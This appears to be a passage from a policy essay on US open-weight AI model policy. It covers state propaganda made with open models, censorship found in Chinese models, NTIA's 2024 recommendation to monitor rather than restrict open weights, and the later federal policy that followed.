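### Propaganda from private servers

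The clearest case of state-linked propaganda made with an open model is Russian. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future published *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a study of CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The network had created at least 200 new sites since March, aimed at the United States, France, Canada and other countries. Recorded Future found that CopyCop generated its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers, so it did not depend on Western AI companies.

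In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues examined DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that had begun rewriting articles with one of OpenAI's closed models in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

Together, these studies give a fairly good picture of the marginal risk. AI increased production, as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted, but a closed model was enough for that. Llama protected CopyCop against being cut off. Neither finding refutes Kapoor and Narayanan, because publishing more articles does not necessarily mean reaching more people, and a network may open hundreds of sites because few people visit any one of them. A restriction on future American releases would have done little to hinder CopyCop, which could have kept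 its copy of Llama or switched to a Chinese model.

### Censorship inside Chinese models

NTIA hoped that people abroad would build on American models and that this would favour democratic values. It did not consider what would happen if Americans and others built on models that Chinese companies had trained to follow the Communist Party's line. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, has since tested whether Chinese models follow that line.

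In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation which found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did when answering questions on politically sensitive subjects. Later that year, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. An American company that tested the model only in English before using it to serve Chinese-speaking customers would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

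These results reveal a form of influence that does not require a campaign. A popular model avoids the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan described because its users come to it with questions, while a propagandist has to attract readers. Those users may not notice what the model leaves out. However, CAISI measured the models' answers, not whether they changed anyone's opinions, and many business uses, such as writing code, rarely involve Chinese politics. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to outcompete foreign ones, so independent replication would be useful.

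Open weights make this kind of censorship easier to study and to undo. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the company built a training set of about 40,000 prompts on them. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if the model had been closed. But most people who use a Chinese model will use it unmodified, and a government could use the same method just as well to train an uncensored model to avoid the same 300 subjects.

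## Why NTIA recommended monitoring and not restriction

NTIA considered three policies for open weights:

- The government could restrict them. It could ban the release of some models, control their export, license the companies that receive them, or make developers widen access in stages.
- It could monitor them, which meant collecting evidence on open and closed models and building the capacity to respond if a risk became unacceptable.
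- It could accept or promote openness, either by leaving developers alone or by supporting them with subsidies and government purchasing.

NTIA chose monitoring. Its reasons come down to five claims:

1. The government should restrict open weights only if their marginal risks substantially outweigh their marginal benefits.
2. The evidence shows neither that restriction is justified now nor that it never will be.
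3. A restriction now would harm research, transparency and competition, and would cut off evidence the government needs.
4. A restriction by the United States alone would fail if other countries released comparable models.
5. Monitoring leaves the government free to restrict later.

### The burden of proof

NTIA put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. It wrote in one passage that the risks must "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits and in another that they must do so "substantially", but it did not define either term. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, had told NTIA that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify restrictions. Databricks, a software company with an open model of its own, argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. NTIA agreed with GitHub but not with Databricks, because it thought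 models were changing too fast to tell whether the risks or the benefits were larger overall.

Releasing a model's weights is permanent, and waiting for strong evidence of harm makes more sense when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 4 and has a one-in-twenty chance of causing harm worth 100. The expected harm is 5, so an official who compared it with the benefits would withhold the weights. An official who waited for proof of harm would probably release them, because 19 times out of 20 there would be no harm to find. This is roughly why MIRI wanted developers to show that a release was safe.

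The second claim is less balanced than it sounds. Half of the finding was bound to be true, because no evidence available in 2024 could have shown that restriction would never be appropriate. In practice, a developer with a model ready that August was free to release it.

In a comment that NTIA quoted, the risk researcher Anthony Barrett advised developers to gather evidence before publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. They would first offer the model through controlled access, and publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. NTIA counted a legal requirement to do this as a form of restriction. Staged release would work well for dangers that outside testers can find. It would work less well against a censorship office, which has no reason to test its plans on a service the developer can monitor when it could wait for the weights.

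### What a restriction would cost at home

NTIA expected open weights to bring most of their benefits through innovation and research. Academics and non-profits that cannot afford to train a large model can still study one, look for safety flaws and test it for bias. CDT cited researchers who used Mistral 7B's weights to make a tenfold cut in the computing power needed to fine-tune it. Companies can search their own sensitive data for signs of a cyberattack without sharing it. Small firms can build products without paying to train a model. NTIA also worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many services rely on a few models that one flaw affects all of them, though it noted that a very popular open model could cause the same problem.

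The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, wrote in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024) that it was building tools on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B because this let it run more experiments for each donated dollar. Using the model also made it less dependent on companies whose policy positions it might oppose. The institute wanted NTIA to start from the assumption that openness is beneficial, and pointed to the record of open-source software. The software company Synopsys had found open-source code in 96 per cent of the 1,607 code bases it reviewed.

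That record is good evidence that free building blocks create value, but much weaker evidence that releasing weights is safe, because programmers can read and repair source code, while nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. NTIA also acknowledged that the benefits have limits, since researchers still need data and computing power, and developers of open models learn less from their users than developers of closed ones do. It accepted that a narrow restriction would sacrifice fewer benefits than a broad one, so its case is strongest against a general ban.

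NTIA argued that a ban would stop the government from gathering evidence. That is true of evidence about technical flaws, which outsiders find by examining released models, but less true of evidence about authoritarian misuse. The main evidence on Chinese surveillance and censorship tools came from OpenAI's records of its own users and from a leak, and releasing more weights would not have produced either.

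### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

CDT had warned that a restriction might be unconstitutional. Chilson and Whitehair based the same argument on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1996 case about encryption software, which the government then regulated as a munition. A federal district court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write. It reasoned that object code, the form a machine runs, is also speech, and compared it to a player piano roll, which gives instructions to an instrument. Chilson and Whitehair considered weights analogous because they also communicate information to a computer.

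The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued the opposite in an April 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. One clear weakness in the analogy with source code is that programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, whereas training produces billions of numbers that no person wrote. *Bernstein* is also a weak precedent. The appeals panel that ruled for Bernstein in 1999 confined its opinion to source code, and the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

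NTIA did not take a side, but it suggested that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges. By that reasoning, the government could more easily restrict a model for its ability to hack than for its ability to write propaganda, and authoritarian misuse would be among the hardest grounds to defend in court.

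### Acting alone and acting later

The encryption dispute also supports the fourth claim. Chilson and Whitehair recalled that President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list partly because people abroad could get strong encryption anyway. NTIA feared the same would happen with AI, and that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules.

In 2024, one could reasonably reply to NTIA's fourth claim that a restriction could at least have delayed rival states, because American open-weight models led. Now that Chinese models lead, a restriction would delay those states little or not at all, so the claim is stronger today than when NTIA made it. NTIA's remedy was to seek agreement with other countries on the scope of any restrictions. That agreement would now have to include China to have much effect.

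The fifth claim, that monitoring keeps restriction available, is true only of models that developers have not yet released. Withholding weights is easier to reverse than releasing them, because a developer can publish them later. Publishing them later does not, however, recover the research and business lost in the meantime.

To keep the option of restricting models, the government also needs a legal tool it can use quickly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended preparing export controls on models with dangerous biological capabilities without imposing them yet. Its reason for haste was that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. NTIA mentioned the Export Administration Act as a possible legal basis for restrictions, but did not examine the question in detail.

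NTIA weakened its case most by conceding that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Much of its recommendation was therefore a request to hire experts and build that capacity. Without it, monitoring would in practice become the third policy, accepting openness. NTIA had objected that this policy would make it harder for the government to understand the risks as they developed.

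### Indicators, thresholds and the runway

Monitoring would work in three steps. First, the government would list specific risks, including unlikely ones, and choose at least one indicator for each. An indicator could be technical, such as a test of what a model can do, or social, such as how widely people use it. Second, officials would compare the indicators with thresholds set in advance. Third, if an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider responses from a prepared list. These could include restricting weights, but also measures outside the model, such as better email filters or controls on dangerous materials.

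NTIA warned against using a single number as a threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was too small to meet Biden's definition, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed nine other factors to consider, including training data, computing power and the number of people using a model.

NTIA proposed testing leading closed models to gather evidence before open-weight models were released, because open-weight models would probably gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and quoted several estimates of its length from the comments. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the health-technology company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, observed that Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about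 eight months. Meta and Hugging Face doubted that any general estimate was possible.

By one measure, the best open-weight model now lags closed models by less time than any of the estimates NTIA quoted, and this was already true when NTIA published its report. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a combined index and looks back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The same method gives a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a week before NTIA's report.

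The research organisation Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag on its own index, averaging four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on the ability being tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for the leading open-weight model on hacking-related tests, so officials would have about twice as long to prepare for hacking as Raschka's overall figure suggests. They could gain more time by testing closed models before release.

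Even so, these periods are short for a government. Biden gave NTIA 270 days just to consult the public and write its report, almost three times the lag that Raschka measured in December. Such a system can work only if officials agree on the thresholds and draft the responses before a closed model gains the ability.

### A template for weapons, and what censorship would need

NTIA's appendix works through one case, in which AI helps someone in the United States build a weapon. One indicator is the training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge. The other is how easily that person can get the materials. A grid lists possible responses for sixteen combinations of the two. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that no law regulates, the listed response is for the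 government to consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an example of how decisions might work and left real cases to experts.

The grid's indicators measure how much models help, whether open or closed, and the response that restricts open weights also restricts access to closed models. Because the grid does not include marginal risk, officials would still have to work out separately how much of the danger came from openness.

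NTIA gave no example involving a repressive government. The right-hand column below is an illustration of what one might look like, with invented figures.

| | NTIA's weapons case | Illustration: a censorship case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | More people can build a weapon | More governments can check everything their citizens post |
| First indicator | Training a person needs | Staff a censor needs per million posts, using the best open-weight model |
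| Second indicator | Availability of materials | Quality of the AI the government already has |
| Test | Experts probe open and closed models | Testers run models on posts that censors deleted and posts they left up |
| Threshold | A master's degree and an unregulated supplier | Fewer than 50 staff, in a country with no AI industry |
| Responses | Restrict models or materials | Restrict weights, or sales of computing equipment to the censor |

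Suppose citizens publish a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break the censor's rules. A model catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the posts that break no rules. Staff must then check 58,500 posts, which takes 59 people if each reads 1,000 a day. If a new model wrongly flags 4 per cent, the number of people needed falls to 49 and crosses the threshold, although citizens are censored almost as much as before. A harsher government could delete every flagged post without checking it, and would then need no staff to read them.

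Censorship has no dividing line as natural as the one for weapons, where it matters a great deal whether an amateur can do what once took an expert. Finding forbidden posts takes the same abilities as sorting customer complaints, so developers could not easily remove the first use without damaging the second. Testers would also struggle with the second indicator, since governments do not publish how well their censorship systems work. The benefits of an open model would go largely to Americans while foreigners suffered the repression, and NTIA offered no way to weigh one against the other.

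It may also have been too late to prevent this use by the time NTIA published its report. Open-weight models could already classify text well in 2024, so a threshold for future releases would not have stopped the basic capability from spreading.

### What became of the advice

NTIA (2024) announced the report in July under the headline *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", which was warmer language than that of the report, which found the evidence inconclusive. The Open Technology Institute and the ACLU, which had both submitted comments to NTIA, welcomed the recommendations. The institute had argued for openness in its comments, so their approval is weak evidence that NTIA had persuaded the sceptics.

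The Biden administration followed NTIA's conclusion in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework. This export rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but could publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military, without one. The department could defend this in 2025 because the strongest models were closed.

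President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to NTIA's report, on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the export rule. Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule two days later.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, moved towards NTIA's third option. It called on the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models, while leaving developers to decide whether to release them. But it kept part of the monitoring, directing CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to test Chinese models for censorship. CAISI has since tested DeepSeek and Kimi for censorship. This is the kind of evidence-gathering NTIA wanted, but it covers foreign models and not foreign governments' use of American ones. No agency appears to have published the thresholds and prepared responses that would complete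 the monitoring system.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up early government access to the most capable models. Participation is voluntary and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plan who said it would not cover open-weight models. In September the White House had still not published its framework for testing models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

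Reviewing only closed models partly fits NTIA's advice, because their abilities give early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But exempting open-weight models means that nobody in government has to check an American one just before its release, the last moment when a check could prevent harm.

Washington has meanwhile been considering how to discourage the use of Chinese models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that the government had "debated a ban and declined it". AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in November that the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Disclosure would give the government information on how widely people have adopted a model, which is one of the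 social indicators NTIA had suggested. It might also reveal the government's own use of Chinese models, since Reuters had found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.
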